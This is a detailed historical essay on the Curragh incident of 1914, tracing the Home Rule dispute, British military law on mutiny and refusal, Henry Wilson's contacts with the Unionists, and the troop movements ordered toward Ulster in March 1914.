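# The Curragh Incident of 1914: British Officers' Refusal to Coerce Ulster, and Collective Refusal as a Political Veto

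## Ireland, Ulster and the British Army before 1912

The Curragh incident was a crisis in British politics and the British army in March 1914. About sixty cavalry officers serving in Ireland, at and around the Curragh camp in County Kildare, told their commander that they would accept dismissal rather than take part in active operations against Unionists in Ulster, the northern province. They had not disobeyed any order. Three days later their brigadier had a written guarantee from the War Office, and within three weeks the war minister and the professional head of the army had both resigned over it. The refusal arose from a dispute over Irish self-government that had divided British politics for nearly thirty years.

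### Home Rule and the House of Lords

From 1801 a single Parliament at Westminster governed Great Britain and Ireland. Home Rule was the plan to give Ireland its own parliament in Dublin, with limited powers, under the British Crown and Parliament. Its opponents called themselves Unionists, a name that covered both the Protestant movement in Ulster and the Conservative party in Britain.

The Liberal prime minister William Gladstone introduced the first Home Rule bill in 1886. As Edward Cummins (1974) recounts in *The Curragh Incident, March, 1914, causes and effects*, eighty-six Irish members supported it, but a large group of Gladstone's own Liberals joined the Conservatives to defeat it, and his government fell. The House of Commons passed his second bill in 1893, but the unelected House of Lords, where Conservatives and their allies had an enormous majority, rejected it. Because the Lords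 could veto any bill, their rejection settled the matter for almost twenty years.

The Lords reopened the question of Home Rule in 1909 by rejecting the Liberal government's budget. The prime minister, Herbert Asquith, called two general elections in 1910, the first over the budget and the second over the Lords' veto, but neither gave him a majority. Cummins gives the seats as follows:

| Party | January 1910 | December 1910 |
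|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 275 | 272 |
| Unionists | 273 | 272 |
| Irish Nationalists | 82 | 84 |
| Labour | 40 | 42 |

After the December 1910 election, the Liberals and Labour had 314 votes between them, and the Unionists and Irish Nationalists together had 356. John Redmond, the Nationalist leader, could therefore turn Asquith out whenever he chose by voting with the Unionists. He wanted an end to the Lords' veto and then Home Rule.

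He got the first of these in the Parliament Act 1911, which the Lords accepted only because the King had agreed to create several hundred new Liberal peers if they refused. Under section 2, a bill could become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passed it in three successive sessions and the Lords rejected it each time. Two years also had to go by between the bill's second reading in the first session (the Commons vote on its principle) and its final passage there in the third. The Commons had to pass the bill in identical form each time (Hansard Society, 2024), so ministers could not add a concession to Ulster partway through without starting the clock again, unless the Lords agreed to the change.

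Asquith introduced the third Home Rule bill in April 1912. It offered a Dublin parliament with a senate and a lower house of 164 members. Westminster would keep control of foreign policy, the armed forces and most taxation, and the Irish parliament could pass no law affecting any church. The number of Irish members at Westminster would fall from 103 to 42. Cummins quotes Asquith's biographer Roy Jenkins, who thought the proposed parliament was closer to a "glorified county council" than to a sovereign assembly. The Commons approved the bill in principle by 372 votes to 271 in May 1912, which meant the Lords could hold it up only until May 1914.

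Asquith and the Unionists disputed whether British voters had agreed to Home Rule. Asquith correctly pointed out that the bill had a substantial majority among members for Great Britain, even without counting Irish votes on either side. Unionists replied, also correctly, that he had admitted his plans for a bill only late in the December 1910 campaign. Elections at the time ran over several weeks, and more than 500 seats had already finished voting by the time he did so.

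### Ulster's objection

About three-quarters of Ireland's people were Catholic, and Ulster Protestants expected a Dublin parliament to serve Catholic interests. Their slogan was "Home Rule is Rome Rule". Linen and shipbuilding had turned Belfast from a small town into a city of some 400,000, and its businessmen feared that a parliament of farmers would put up barriers to trade with Britain. Ronald McNeill, who wrote *Ulster's Stand For Union* (1922) as an insider in the movement, held that Ulster Unionists had made up their minds against any Dublin parliament and worried little about what powers it might have. If he was right, the safeguards in Asquith's bill did not address their main objection. Andrew Bonar Law, who led the Conservative opposition from 1911, also opposed a Dublin parliament on grounds of nationality. McNeill quotes him telling the Commons that the gulf between "the two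 peoples in Ireland" was far wider than the gulf between Ireland and Great Britain.

Ulster itself was divided. Redmond pointed out in 1911 that Catholic Nationalists were the majority in five of its nine counties (Cavan, Donegal, Fermanagh, Monaghan and Tyrone). Protestants were the majority in Antrim, Armagh, Down and Londonderry, but these counties had sizeable Nationalist minorities, and one Belfast constituency returned a Nationalist, Joseph Devlin. Redmond's figures showed how hard it would be to draw a boundary, but they did not justify his conclusion that there was no Ulster question, since the Protestants of the north-east were numerous, concentrated and determined. Excluding all nine counties would keep five of them from the parliament that most of their people wanted, while excluding only four would abandon the Protestants in the other five.

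Talk of armed resistance went back to the first Home Rule bill in 1886, when the Conservative politician Lord Randolph Churchill gave Ulster the rallying cry "Ulster will fight; Ulster will be right". He privately called the tactic playing the "Orange card", after the Orange Order, the Protestant fraternal society. In September 1911 Sir Edward Carson, the Dublin-born barrister who led the Ulster Unionists, told a large crowd at Craigavon, near Belfast, that they must be ready to govern Protestant Ulster themselves on the morning Home Rule passed. In January 1912 a Colonel Wallace, acting for the movement's leaders, got a Belfast magistrate's permission for Orange lodges to practise military drill. He said the members wanted only to become more efficient citizens in defence of the constitution. Some Liberals laughed at them when they began drilling with dummy rifles.

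On 28 September 1912, which Unionists named Ulster Day, crowds attended special church services and signed the Solemn League and Covenant, a pledge that Carson's lieutenant Sir James Craig had adapted from a seventeenth-century Scottish one. The signatories declared themselves loyal subjects of George V and promised to use "all means which may be found necessary" to defeat Home Rule, and to refuse to recognise the authority of a Dublin parliament if one was set up. Cummins puts the number of signatures by 1914 at half a million.

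The Ulster Volunteers grew out of the same clubs and lodges. McNeill says that no recognised authority ever formally founded them. Local units had drilled since 1911, many under former army officers, and early in 1913 the movement's Standing Committee merged them into one force, limited to 100,000 men who had all signed the Covenant. Lord Roberts, a widely admired retired field marshal, spent some weeks looking for a commander and in June 1913 proposed Lieutenant-General Sir George Richardson, a retired officer of the Indian army. The force had between fifty and sixty thousand men when Richardson reached Belfast in July, and it was at full strength by February 1914. Retired officers commanded many of its battalions, and so did officers on half pay, who had no current post but still held the King's commission.

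Asquith let Carson's activities continue, though he thought them plainly illegal. According to Cummins's summary of his memoirs, he wrote that a prosecution would have had to take place in Ireland, where no jury would convict. He also wanted power to pass peacefully to the new parliament, and did not expect to achieve that by jailing opposition leaders.

### The pledge at Blenheim

In July 1912 the Unionists held a rally in the park of Blenheim Palace in Oxfordshire. According to a cable report headed *Civil War* in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, the Duke of Marlborough presided, and many members of Parliament and thousands of delegates attended. Bonar Law told them that if the government tried to take away Ulstermen's birthright without the clearly expressed will of the people, as part of a "corrupt parliamentary bargain", they would be justified in resisting "by all means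 in their power, including force". He said he could imagine no length of resistance to which Ulster might go that he and most of the British people would not support.

When Redmond challenged him about the speech in the Commons, Bonar Law withdrew nothing. The Spectator (1912) reported him as saying that he had written the words down beforehand, that every member of his party endorsed them, and that the country had faced nothing so serious since 1642, the year the English Civil War began. Asquith called the speech a "declaration of war against Constitutional Government". Bonar Law, who would probably be prime minister if the Liberals fell, had said in public that resistance in Ulster was legitimate, so an army officer who refused to help suppress it could expect sympathy from the next government.

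### How the army was commanded

Officers held their commissions from the King, but ministers answerable to Parliament controlled the army. The Secretary of State for War, a member of the Cabinet, presided over the Army Council, the body of ministers, generals and officials that governed the army from the War Office in London. Colonel John Seely became Secretary of State in 1912. The Council's senior soldier was the Chief of the Imperial General Staff, Sir John French, who advised on operations but did not command the troops at home. The army had abolished the post of commander-in-chief in 1904.

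Ireland was a regional command under General Sir Arthur Paget, the Commander-in-Chief, who had his headquarters in Dublin. He had two infantry divisions. Major-General Sir Charles Fergusson commanded one of them, the 5th, at the Curragh, which History Today's *The Curragh Incident* describes as the army's principal base in the country. Brigadier-General Hubert Gough's 3rd Cavalry Brigade was separate from the divisions. It comprised the 4th Hussars and the 5th and 16th Lancers, three of the thirty-one cavalry regiments that The Long, Long Trail's *Constitution of the Military Forces of the Crown* counts in the whole army. An instruction from the Cabinet to a troop of lancers thus went through Seely and the Army Council, then Paget, then Gough, then a regimental colonel, and each of them could reword it.

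### Who the officers were

The historian Gerard Oram puts the officer corps at about 28,000 in 1914, which probably includes reservists and the part-time Territorials. Regular officers were far fewer, and for most of them the army was a career for life. Cummins describes them as conservative in outlook, without specifying a party, often from families that had served for several generations, and proud of their reputation for obedience. They also felt personally bound to the King, who had signed most of their commissions. In Ulster this loyalty was a reason both to obey orders and to hesitate, because the people they might have to fight had sworn loyalty to the same King.

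Many British officers had Irish Protestant relations. Cummins, drawing on Bonar Law's biographer Robert Blake, writes that the land reforms of the late nineteenth century had reduced the fortunes of Anglo-Irish landowning families, whose younger sons then joined the army in large numbers. He concludes that Ulstermen were particularly numerous among the officers, but he gives no figure, and the inference is weak because the reforms hit landlords all over Ireland. Gough's family, for example, lived in Tipperary, in the south. The tie was to Protestant Ireland as a whole, and officers without a home in Ulster could feel it too.

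### Obedience, mutiny and leaving the army

Soldiers had long had a duty to help the civil authorities keep order when the police could not, which lawyers called aid to the civil power. *Orders for the Guidance of the Troops* (1919), the official rules for Ireland, came out five years after the crisis but shows how this worked. A magistrate who faced or expected a riot sent the army a requisition for troops. He stayed with them and, if there was time, read a proclamation under the Riot Act ordering the crowd to disperse. He then asked the officer in command to act.

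The soldiers remained subject to the ordinary law throughout. Seely explained the consequence to his generals in December 1913, and the government published his explanation the following March. According to a press summary in Papers Past, he said that a superior's orders did not protect a soldier from the civil law, and that a soldier would be justified in refusing an "unreasonable and outrageous" order, such as one to massacre Orange demonstrators who were endangering nobody. This left open who was to judge. In April 1914 the Conservative member Henry Terrell asked whether it was the commanding officer, his subordinates or the rank and file, and whether the two adjectives meant the same thing. The War Office minister Harold Tennant replied, in Hansard for 8 April 1914, that an order had to be both unreasonable and outrageous, so a merely unwise order would not justify refusal.

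All these rules were designed for riots. They were much less suited to a campaign against a drilled force of 100,000 men. The catalogue entry for the War Office's *Recent events in the Irish Command*, the government paper that printed Seely's statement, similarly distinguishes operations to maintain order and protect property from a decision to "initiate active operations".

Military law enforced this duty. The Army Discipline and Regulation Act 1879, whose provisions Parliament carried over into the Army Act of 1881, stayed in force only if Parliament renewed it each year. Section 7 made it a crime punishable by death to cause a mutiny, conspire with others to cause one, or join one. The same penalty applied to anyone who was present at a mutiny and did not do his utmost to suppress it, and to anyone who knew of an intended mutiny and did not tell his commanding officer. The section did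 not define mutiny, but the *Manual of Military Law*, the War Office's handbook for courts martial, took it to mean collective insubordination, or a combination of two or more people to resist lawful military authority.

Section 9 dealt with disobedience by an individual. Wilful defiance of a lawful command given in person by a superior carried a maximum penalty of death. Other disobedience carried penal servitude on active service, and at other times an officer risked being cashiered, which meant being dismissed in disgrace and barred from serving the Crown again. Both offences required an actual command, but section 7 did not, which is one reason people still argue about whether the officers of 1914 were mutineers. Only a general court martial could try an officer in peacetime, and in the United Kingdom it needed at least nine members, according to The Long, Long Trail's *Military law reinforces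 discipline*.

An officer who wanted no part in a campaign could try to leave before any order reached him by "sending in his papers", which meant asking permission to resign or retire. The authorities could refuse, as the War Office did by telegram on the night of 20 March 1914. If they agreed, he left with his reputation intact and, if he had served long enough, with a pension known as retired pay. Officers who left before completing their full term received it as a privilege and on conditions, as Tennant told the Commons (Hansard, 22 July 1914). A question in Hansard for 13 March 1911 mentions £300 a year for a major retiring at forty-eight, about three times what a skilled workman earned.

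The Crown could dismiss an officer without a trial, because he held his commission at the King's pleasure. A dismissed officer lost his profession and his standing, and officers in 1914 assumed that he lost his pension too. A lieutenant with private money and three years' service could bear these losses more easily than a major of forty-five.

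## Early doubts about the army's obedience, 1912 to February 1914

Ministers had at least six months' notice that officers might refuse to act against Ulster. Cummins notes that as early as 1886, during the first Home Rule debates, a Conservative politician predicted that the army would not obey an order to shoot down Ulster Unionists. In the summer of 1913 the former Conservative prime minister Arthur Balfour asked the government in the Commons whether it meant to give such an order. By then the Ulster Volunteers had grown into a force that the police could not handle alone, so ministers had to take the question seriously.

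### The warnings of autumn 1913

In September 1913 Sir John French told the government and King George V that the army might split if it had to act against the Ulster Volunteers, and that some serving officers might side with them. The King shared this worry and asked Asquith whether it was right to put such a strain on the troops' discipline and loyalty. Asquith replied that discipline and loyalty required soldiers to bear any such strain within the law. He described an officer's duty correctly but did not address French's warning that some officers might not do it.

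Carson publicly encouraged the doubt. After reviewing Volunteers in Belfast that month, he said that some of the greatest generals in the army had promised to come over and help if needed. He had every reason to exaggerate, but a careful minister could hardly assume that he was doing so. At about the same time, a newspaper reported that officers were already talking of resigning.

In October Seely and French called Paget to the War Office to discuss what the army would do. A letter of 19 October from Paget, who would command the troops, suggests that he wanted a partial mobilisation to prepare for a campaign, whereas Seely seems to have had policing in mind. On 24 October Seely wrote to Asquith about using Major-General Sir Nevil Macready, a War Office director who had managed the troops during the 1910 Tonypandy riots in the south Wales coalfield. Augustine Birrell, the minister responsible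 for Ireland, had also consulted Macready about using soldiers in the Belfast riots of 1912. Seely sent Macready to report on the police in Belfast and Dublin, and Macready found the Irish constabulary demoralised and lethargic, with a poor intelligence service. The army would therefore have to do much of the work if trouble came.

Other senior soldiers preferred not to think about whether troops would obey an order that nobody had given. Sir Spencer Ewart, the Adjutant-General, asked his aide, Captain Wyndham Childs, what he would do in an Ulster crisis. Childs said he would not consider his position until the breaking point, which he put at the movement of the rifle from "ready" to "present". Sir William Robertson, the Director of Military Training, told uneasy officers to go away, stop thinking about it and get on with their jobs, but Seely decided to address the question.

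### Seely's instructions to the generals

On 16 December 1913 Seely met the generals commanding in England, Wales and Ireland, Paget among them. He had heard talk that officers might refuse to march into Ulster and wanted a settled policy.

He started with the law on force, including a soldier's right to refuse an "unreasonable and outrageous" order. No soldier of any rank could use more force than was needed to keep order and protect life and property. Soldiers who had been led to expect an outrageous order were therefore "justified in contemplating refusal to obey".

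Seely then told the generals that no government had ever intended to give such an order, but that troops might have to support the civil power where the police could not hold their own. People outside the army had been urging soldiers to disobey lawful orders of that kind, and Seely rejected the idea that officers and men could "pick and choose" which to obey. He told the generals to explain all this to their officers. According to the cable report in Papers Past's *Colonel Seely and the Officers*, he would hold the generals individually responsible if anyone in their commands did anything to subvert discipline. He also said he would remove any officer who asked to resign because he was thinking of disobeying a lawful order.

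Cummins thinks the statement "borders on the unintelligible" and that its parts conflict so badly that it is meaningless. This is too harsh, because a soldier can consistently refuse a murderous order and obey a lawful one. Cummins also objects that responsibility for an order lies with the man who gives it, but the law as Seely described it also held the man who carried it out responsible, so this is an objection to the law.

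The main problem was that Seely did not address the order officers were worried about. Hardly any of them expected to be told to fire on a peaceful procession, but they thought they might have to march against the Ulster Volunteers, perhaps in a city where nobody was rioting. It was unclear whether that would be protecting life and property or war. An officer who thought it monstrous to fight people for wanting to stay British could find support in the passage on outrageous orders, while another could read the passage on picking and choosing and conclude that he had to march.

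The statement also created a difficulty for any officer who had scruples about serving in Ulster. Nobody had given any order, so he could not know whether it would be lawful. He risked removal if he told his general early, so that the army had time to replace him, and a court martial if he kept quiet and then refused on the day. If a colonel told his general in January that he could not serve in Ulster, the general could report him for removal, or assure him that no such operation was planned and hope that none would be ordered. The passages that Cummins prints neither directed the generals to find out what their officers would do nor forbade them to ask.

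According to Papers Past's *General Paget's Emphatic Denial*, Asquith told the Commons in March 1914 that the generals had also heard the previous December that officers domiciled in the area might be excused. The exception was humane and probably sensible, but it conflicted with the rule against picking and choosing, because an officer could be excused from a lawful order for where he lived but not for his conscience. Officers with relations in Ulster but homes elsewhere were bound to ask whether the exception covered them.

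Seely assured the generals that the army had been "quite steady", and that nobody had reported any indiscipline over Ulster in the past year. This was no doubt true, but it was weak evidence that soldiers would obey in future, because no one had yet ordered them to do anything there.

### Henry Wilson's two roles

Meanwhile, Major-General Sir Henry Wilson, one of French's directors, was telling the opposition what the army would do. Wilson had been Director of Military Operations since 1910. Mulhall, in *A historic meeting of men, totally ignorant of their subject*, describes his official priority as a mobilisation plan for a conflict between France and Germany. Wilson came from an Irish Protestant family with Antrim roots and had grown up in County Longford. He was also a protégé of Lord Roberts, who had found a commander for the Ulster Volunteers.

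History Ireland's *Field-Marshal, Sir Henry Wilson* traces his friendship with Bonar Law to a two-hour conversation about foreign affairs at a friend's house, reputedly his wife's idea. They then met regularly, which gave Bonar Law inside information on the country's defences and officers' views on Home Rule, and gave Wilson a hearing from a man who might soon be prime minister.

Most of what is known about these contacts comes from Wilson's diary. Major-General Charles Callwell, a close friend, printed long extracts from it in his authorised biography of 1927, five years after Irish republicans assassinated Wilson. Callwell admitted leaving out some passages and some of the ruder remarks about individuals. But the extracts still badly damaged Wilson's reputation, and a friend is unlikely to have made the intrigues look worse than they were.

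In November 1913 Wilson told French that he could not "fire on the North at the direction of Redmond", and that using force would split the army. He advised French to put in writing that he could not answer for the whole army if the government acted in Ulster. He also told Bonar Law that "if we were ordered to coerce Ulster there would be ...".

Wilson also advised the Unionists on how to keep the army out. He suggested to Bonar Law that Carson should pledge the Ulster Volunteers to fight for Britain in any foreign war, because this would make it even harder to use troops against them. He told the planners of the Volunteers' campaign not to seize arms depots, because raids would cost them the army's sympathy. Ministers justified the troop movements of March 1914 by the danger of such raids. Wilson was delighted when Lord Milner, a former colonial governor who was organising English support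 for Ulster, told him over lunch that a Conservative government would reinstate any officer who resigned. An officer who believed this had much less to fear from dismissal, although it is not clear how many regimental officers heard of Milner's assurance.

In January 1914 Wilson went to Belfast, ostensibly to lecture on the Balkans, and visited the Ulster Unionist offices. He wrote approvingly of the Volunteers' discipline and spirit and said he must come back to "see the troops at work". When Seely asked him about Ulster early in February, Wilson told him that the government was finished because it faced 100,000 men who were in deadly earnest.

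Seely therefore had the warning from a second senior soldier, but Wilson was a poor witness. He wanted the army to be unusable in Ulster and had not counted the officers who would refuse, and each time he repeated his forecast to politicians he made it a little more likely to come true. French's warning in September is better evidence, since French had no strong feelings about Home Rule. Cummins calls Wilson's conduct subversion at the least, and close to mutiny. Robert Blake, quoted in History Ireland, wrote that Wilson seems to have thought it "quite compatible with his official duties" to pass confidential information to Bonar Law. Judged only by whether he obeyed orders, Wilson did nothing wrong until he had an order to disobey, but he did more to deprive the government of its army than most of the officers who later offered to leave it.

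### The plan to amend the Army Act

Bonar Law also had a way to stop the army that did not depend on officers, because military law lapsed unless Parliament renewed it each year. The UK Parliament's *Army (Annual) Act* (1905), a typical example of the yearly law, begins by stating that keeping a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent is illegal. *Strachey, Bonar Law and the Army* (Gollin, 1964) traces the arrangement to the settlement of 1689, when Parliament made sure that no king could again use an army against it.

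Under the plan, the Lords would amend the annual Army Bill in the spring of 1914 so that the army could not be used against Ulster until after a general election. If the Commons accepted the amendment, the government would lose its means of enforcing Home Rule. If the Commons rejected it and the Lords insisted, the bill would fail and the existing Act would expire, along with the code under which courts martial punished mutiny and disobedience. Ministers could not use the Parliament Act to override the Lords in time, because that took two years and they needed the bill within weeks. In practice Asquith would have had to call an election.

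Bonar Law had raised the idea of amending the Army Act in a letter to The Times in 1911. On 30 January 1914 he formally proposed it to Balfour and to Lord Lansdowne, who led the party in the Lords. According to Smith (1994), in *The Tories and Ireland*, he chose that moment because he expected Asquith to offer Ulster a compromise that sounded generous, wait for the Unionists to reject it, and then hold an election in which they looked like fanatics. Amending the Act would force an election first, on whether the army should coerce Ulster without the electors' consent, which suited him much better.

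Unionists outside Parliament were already making the same case. A December letter in The Spectator (1913) accused a single-chamber majority of wanting to use the army to impose its will on people it was afraid to consult. Wilson at first opposed the plan, but Bonar Law "entirely persuaded" him. He wrote, "Desperate measures are required to save a desperate situation".

Many Conservatives hated the plan. They had spent years accusing the Liberals of neglecting the German threat, and their leader now proposed to risk the discipline of the whole army. Smith records that the shadow cabinet turned against the idea on 12 March. Two days later Sir Henry Craik, a Conservative member, asked Bonar Law where it would end if they began to limit discipline by law. Some of the plan's most vehement critics went to St Loe Strachey, the editor of The Spectator, although they disliked him for opposing their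 policy on tariffs. Strachey threatened to publish. Bonar Law met him the day before the officers at the Curragh gave their answer and begged him not to. Strachey agreed only when Bonar Law promised not to go ahead while the party was divided.

Gollin gives Strachey most of the credit for stopping the plan. The dates suggest he played a smaller part, because the shadow cabinet had hardened against the plan five days before he first wrote to Lord Curzon, another Conservative leader, about the danger. Strachey's threat probably ended a plan that was already failing.

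Bonar Law told Craik that the plan for the Lords to withhold consent to the annual Army Act was "strictly constitutional", since Parliament had kept the Act precisely to stop a government from using the army against the will of the people. He had a point about the history, but the Act had been meant to protect Parliament from the Crown. In 1914 the elected Commons supported the government, and the plan would have given the unelected Lords another route to the general veto they had lost only three years before. Gollin thinks Bonar Law himself understood that the plan was an unprecedented breach of custom.

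Even so, the Lords' scheme was in some ways more defensible than a veto by officers. The Lords would have voted in public on a printed text, and the government could have responded by calling an election. A refusal by officers involves no vote, and an election does not settle it, because the winning party still needs someone to carry out its orders. On the other hand, the Lords would have endangered discipline in every garrison of the Empire to prevent one operation, while officers who offered to leave mainly risked their own careers, at least at first. The two methods were also not entirely separate, since Wilson, a serving general, was encouraging politicians to take away his own ministry's legal control of the army.

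Parliament had more ordinary ways to limit what soldiers could be asked to do. When the annual Army Bill came up in April 1914, a member moved that troops called out against unarmed crowds should not use modern rifles. The debate went back to the shootings at Featherstone, a Yorkshire colliery town, where soldiers had killed two men who were on their way home from a prayer meeting and had nothing to do with the disturbance (Hansard, 1914). That clause would have applied to unarmed crowds in any dispute, whereas Bonar Law's amendment would have protected only Ulster in the Home Rule dispute, where his party backed Ulster's resistance.

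### Officers and the American war

When officers did refuse in March 1914, their defenders could cite precedents. According to *Grim Outlook*, a cable report of 22 March on Papers Past, The Observer, a Unionist newspaper, recalled the British officers who declined in 1777 to fight the American colonists. It also mentioned John Churchill, later Duke of Marlborough, who abandoned James II during the invasion of 1688 and helped bring him down, so he was an odd choice for anyone trying to reassure the public.

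*Those Who Could Not Serve* (Ruppert, 2017) collects the stories of British officers who were unwilling to fight in America, several of them from 1775 and 1776. When the 22nd Foot received orders for America, Captain the Earl of Effingham wrote to the Secretary at War that he could not "bear arms against my fellow subjects in America" in a cause that was not clear to him. He asked to retire and gave up his right to sell the commission he had bought, asking only to keep his rank so that he could serve against a foreign enemy. Colonel James Cuninghame refused to go with the 45th Foot and went on half pay, but later became governor of Barbados and a major-general. Admiral Augustus Keppel said he would do his duty if the King wanted him, "but not in the line of America", and in 1778 took command of the Channel fleet against France. Captain James Wilson resigned his commission in 1776 and won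 a parliamentary seat in Antrim, in Ulster, by 109 votes.

Officers had earlier refused on grounds of conscience to fight fellow subjects, and had kept their honour and sometimes their careers. This precedent supports Bonar Law's demand in the Commons on 24 March 1914, as reported in Papers Past, that officers who refused on conscientious grounds should be able to resign without forfeiture.

It does not show that the state had routinely excused such officers. An officer in 1775 could try to exchange into another regiment, but he needed the agreement of both colonels, the Secretary at War and the King. He could ask to sell his commission, but in February 1775 the King announced that he would hear no more such requests from regiments under orders for America. Some officers who stayed away may have had ordinary reasons. Ruppert finds that 12 per cent of the members of Parliament who held commissions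 resigned them between 1774 and 1783, against a usual peacetime rate of 1.5 per cent, but he attributes many of the resignations to majors and lieutenant-colonels who saw no prospect of promotion. General Sir Jeffrey Amherst turned down the American command in 1775, and historians still do not know why.

The officers who sympathised with the Americans refused one at a time. Effingham and Cuninghame left when their own regiments were ordered to sail, and other men took their places. Neither asked the government to promise anything about its policy, and the war went on for years without them. In 1914 most of the officers of a brigade gave the same answer on the same day, before they had any order to fight, and the government could not easily replace them. The American case is a good precedent for an individual who wants to leave, but a poor one when a whole group's departure would stop the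 operation.

This difference also bears on Blake's claim, in History Today, that the Curragh was the only break since the seventeenth century in the British tradition of military neutrality in politics. The American refusals were separate acts that left policy unchanged, so they do not refute him, but they make the tradition look younger than he suggests. Officers of the 1770s sat in Parliament, voted against the war and kept their rank. In 1766 General Sir George Howard had told the Commons that if he were ordered to enforce the American laws, he would draw his sword and soon afterwards sheathe it in his own body.

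## The orders of 14 to 19 March 1914 and the dispute over their purpose

On 9 March 1914, in his last offer to Ulster before the crisis, Asquith proposed that any Ulster county could vote to stay out of Home Rule for six years, after which it would come in automatically. Redmond agreed reluctantly, and Carson called the offer "a sentence of death with a stay of execution for six years". Carson still left some room for a bargain. The Conservative Austen Chamberlain recalled in Hansard for 28 April 1914 that Carson had offered to consult his friends in Ireland if the counties could stay out until Parliament decided to bring them in. Ten days after Asquith's offer, ministers were sending troops and warships towards Ulster. They said they were protecting stores of weapons from raiders, while Unionists said the government meant to provoke a rising and crush it.

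### The police reports and the Cabinet committee

Ministers had been receiving reports about the Ulster Volunteers' intentions since December 1913. According to Cummins, agents in Ulster reported that the Volunteers were gathering information on the police, the coastguard, post offices and railway stations, and that some hotheads might march on Dublin. Early in March Asquith told the Cabinet and the King that the latest police reports pointed to possible surprise attacks on barracks and arms depots.

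Asquith never published these reports, and Cummins calls their source one of the unsolved mysteries of the affair. They did not come from Paget, or from Brigadier-General Count Edward Gleichen, who commanded the infantry brigade in Ulster. Cummins doubts Asquith's statement that they came from the police, because Macready had found the Irish constabulary's intelligence so poor. But a poor intelligence service can still send alarming reports, so Macready's finding is a better reason to doubt the reports' accuracy than to doubt that the police wrote them.

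On 11 March, by McNeill's account, the Cabinet appointed a committee to deal with Ulster. Lord Crewe, the Secretary of State for India, chaired it, and the other members were Winston Churchill, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the navy minister), Seely, Birrell and the Attorney-General, Sir John Simon. Cummins writes that Crewe, whom Asquith had chosen as a restraining influence, fell ill and that Simon apparently did nothing, which left Churchill and Seely in control. This probably exaggerates how far the two acted alone. The Home Secretary, Reginald McKenna, included both Crewe and Simon in his list of those present at the War Office on 18 March (Hansard, 6 April 1914), so all five members were there when the main orders took shape.

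Also on 11 March, the Cabinet agreed to station a battle squadron at Lamlash, on the Scottish island of Arran, about sixty miles from Belfast.

### The speech and the letter of 14 March

On Saturday 14 March Churchill spoke at Bradford. He said that Asquith's offer had been a hard sacrifice for the Irish Nationalists and that the Unionists had answered it with talk of violence. He called Carson's provisional government, which planned to rule Ulster if Home Rule passed, a self-elected group engaged in "a treasonable conspiracy". He said there were worse things than bloodshed, and warned that the first British soldier killed by an Orangeman would cause an explosion in the country. Ulster could have peace if it wanted it, he said, but if it wanted only to wreck Home Rule by force, then "let us go forward together and put these grave matters to the proof".

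Those last words became the most quoted of the crisis. They were conditional, but a listener in Belfast could reasonably have taken them as a threat. Chamberlain told the Commons that Liberal members had welcomed Churchill warmly when he returned on the Monday, and that Asquith had said he approved of the speech's tone.

On the day of the speech the War Office wrote to Paget that, according to reports, people might try to seize arms, ammunition and other government stores in various parts of Ireland. It ordered him to take special precautions at once. It considered four depots, at Armagh, Omagh, Carrickfergus and Enniskillen, "insufficiently guarded" and especially liable to attack, and told him to "take the necessary steps" there and report. He was also to warn officers in charge of barracks never to leave them without adequate armed guards. The passages that Cummins prints contain no order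 to send more troops to the four depots, although Seely evidently expected Paget to do so.

### Paget declines to move troops

On Monday 16 March Seely telegraphed Paget to ask what he had done. He wanted an answer by eight the next morning and Paget at the War Office on Wednesday with detailed plans. Paget first replied that he had taken all available steps. In a second telegram on 17 March, printed in Hansard for 16 April 1914, he said that he was not moving troops north but had enough men ready to go at short notice.

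He explained himself in a letter of the same day, which McKenna read to the Commons and which appears in Hansard for 2 April 1914. A company from Londonderry already guarded Enniskillen, and he would enlarge the small detachment at Carrickfergus. He proposed to remove the reserve weapons from Armagh and Omagh, which would take about eight days. He admitted it would be safer to guard both places with infantry from Mullingar, in the Irish midlands, but he thought moving the troops would "create intense excitement in Ulster and possibly precipitate a crisis".

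Paget's plan was sensible, since raiders could not steal rifles already moved to Dublin. Gleichen had also advised him in December against sending more troops into Ulster. But Paget weakened his case by writing that his command had no intelligence service and that he got all his reliable political information second-hand, which made it hard for him to judge how urgent the danger was.

The letter had little effect, because Paget reached London before anyone at the War Office dealt with it. By then soldiers at the two depots had started packing the ammunition. McKenna said ministers had told Paget to leave it where it was and send more troops instead.

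### The meetings of 18 March

Paget met the committee's five ministers at the War Office on the morning of Wednesday 18 March. French, Ewart, Macready and some other officers also attended. Paget again suggested emptying the depots, and the ministers overruled him. Birrell thought the Volunteers would not fight as long as the troop movements were not provocative. French disliked scattering soldiers in small detachments. That afternoon Paget and the senior officers met Asquith and some of his colleagues at Downing Street.

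McKenna later told the Commons that nobody had kept notes of the discussions, but there were two short records of what the meetings decided, which Asquith published in Hansard for 4 May 1914. In the morning, ministers and generals agreed to reinforce Omagh, Armagh, Dundalk, Enniskillen and Carrickfergus and to move the troops in Belfast to Holywood, four miles away. In the afternoon they confirmed this, added that an adequate guard should stay in Belfast, and set the moves for Friday night.

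Paget then telegraphed the details to Major-General Lovick Friend, his deputy in Dublin, and added Newry, which appears in neither record. The table compares his proposals of 17 March with the orders Friend received.

| Place | Paget's proposal, 17 March | Orders after the meetings of 18 March |
|---|---|---|
| Enniskillen | Keep the existing company | 300 men |
| Omagh | Remove reserve arms to Enniskillen | 300 men |
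| Armagh | Remove reserve arms to Dublin | 100 men |
| Carrickfergus | Enlarge the small detachment | 100 men, by sea |
| Dundalk and Newry | None | One battalion |
| Belfast | None | Battalion at Victoria Barracks to move to Holywood |

The Bedfordshire Regiment supplied the 800 men for the four depots, and the Duke of Cornwall's Light Infantry went to Dundalk and Newry. The Dorsetshire Regiment, which was leaving Belfast, was to take all its ammunition and the bolts of any spare rifles it could not carry. Paget asked Friend to make the moves simultaneously if possible and to complete them in secret by dawn on Saturday 21 March. When the Unionist MP Leo Amery later asked why the moves had to be simultaneous, Asquith replied that this was the best and most effective way to carry out the decision (Hansard, 27 April 1914).

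Ministers also chose Macready to replace Gleichen in command of the troops in Belfast. He carried a dormant commission as military governor of the city, which he could bring into force when he thought it necessary. Asquith explained that the government wanted an officer with special experience of civil disturbances.

Paget had full discretion to move his forces as events required, and could ask for large reinforcements from England. According to Cummins, who takes the list from Randolph Churchill's biography of his father, ministers told him to be ready for six situations, which might arise separately or together:

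1. armed opposition to the troops on their way to the depots;
2. attacks on the depots or on the artillery at Dundalk;
3. the destruction of railway lines;
4. serious fighting between Protestants and Catholics in Belfast;
5. disorder in the south and west, with Catholics attacking Protestants;
6. an organised movement of the Ulster Volunteers under their responsible leaders.

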